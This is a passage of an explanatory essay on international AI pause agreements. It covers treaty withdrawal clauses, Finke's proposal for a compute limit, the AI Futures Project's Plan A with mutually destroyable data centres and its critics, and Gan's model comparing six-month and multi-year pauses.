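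START also allowed either country to withdraw during its 15-year term, with six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. A government may be more willing to join an agreement it can leave, and the notice period gives the others time to prepare.

Countries sometimes stop participating in a treaty without formally withdrawing from it. New START, the 2010 successor to START, required only three months' notice to withdraw, but Russia instead suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in 2026.

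### When a pause should end

FLI never settled whether its pause would end after a fixed time or when AI was safe enough to continue. Finke looked for guidance in treaties on weapons and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to verify, but companies can prepare to speed up as soon as it passes, and they can lobby against an extension. Governments could instead end the pause after a period without serious AI accidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident deliberately, and that a good safety record with existing models may be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. A council of experts could judge the risk more directly, but governments might not accept its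 judgement, especially if they cared more about unemployment than about losing control of AI.

Finke therefore recommends a compromise for an agreement between China and NATO members to limit training compute. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to react if an outsider obtained enough chips and started to build one.

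This plan allows a more realistic amount of time for safety research than FLI's six-month pause, but its five years is more than three times as long as support lasts in Gan's main example. Finke also assumes that members could not shut down one another's AI projects and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation would be a weak deterrent if a government thought that breaking out of the agreement would give it lasting dominance.

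The Scher draft is much stricter, because a country that left would have to give up its large computing clusters. Countries would have little to gain by leaving, but some might refuse to sign.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a longer agreement called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI more slowly, pause in 2035 when it matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. They audit each other's data centres, and companies publish their training methods. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says the pause could last longer if nobody has worked out how to make stronger AI safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent.

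Under Plan A, both countries keep building data centres. The plan favours making models more capable by using more chips rather than by inventing better algorithms, partly because algorithms can leak to secret projects and chips are easier to guard. Extra computing power also lets developers choose less efficient designs that people can supervise more easily.

If the agreement collapsed, however, both countries would resume the race with far more chips than before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how much chips matter is right, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would run about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take about two weeks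 in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

One proposed solution is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending permission signals. If the agreement failed, each country would lose its new data centres and fall back on a smaller stock of chips, in proportion to what it had before. The idea is somewhat similar to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the others through AI.

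Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks could therefore stop countries from enforcing the agreement. China's computing power would also fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, because China had so much less before the agreement. To prevent either country from quickly rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A president who had not signed the agreement might well refuse to carry out the threat.

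Forethought instead favours stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting capabilities grow slowly through better algorithms. This would remove the cause of the shrinking window in Gan's game, but it would make secret projects more dangerous, since they could copy the new algorithms.

Plan A's pause might still last longer than Gan's main example suggests. Under the plan, computing power grows by 26 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040, whereas Gan assumes that it quadruples every year. But publishing training methods would help China catch up, and equal rivals have less time to respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more basic objection that the plan covers how each country could monitor and destroy the other's chips but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions together.

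*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. It puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20 per cent. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives these dangers as reasons not to let the slowdown drag on. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran "barely made it two years".

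### Six months or several years

A six-month pause avoids many of these problems because it gives a cheater little time. In Gan's model, a follower can overtake a paused leader only if it catches up before the scheduled restart. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up cannot overtake the leader during a six-month pause, even without monitoring, though it can narrow the gap.

In 2023, Chinese developers were too far behind to catch up in six months, so the United States could have kept its lead with very little monitoring of China. China would have had more reason than the United States to insist on inspections, because Google was probably the company closest to exceeding the limit. By 2026 the American lead had shrunk, so even a six-month pause would have needed closer monitoring.

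A short pause is also less likely to collapse for political reasons. If the 50 per cent risk over ten years were spread evenly, it would be about 7 per cent a year and 3 per cent over six months.

A longer pause could prevent much more harm. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI. If the other country's project remains dangerous until it is finished too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if both countries race.

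Governments could try to combine the advantages by agreeing to six months at a time, which is one way to read FLI's "at least 6 months". But if both sides expected another extension, a cheater would no longer have to finish before the current six months ran out. The world would also have more computing power at each renewal, so inspectors would have to work faster. In Gan's main example, an inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breakout is just fast enough on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so the same system would detect the breakout after the leader had lost its lead.
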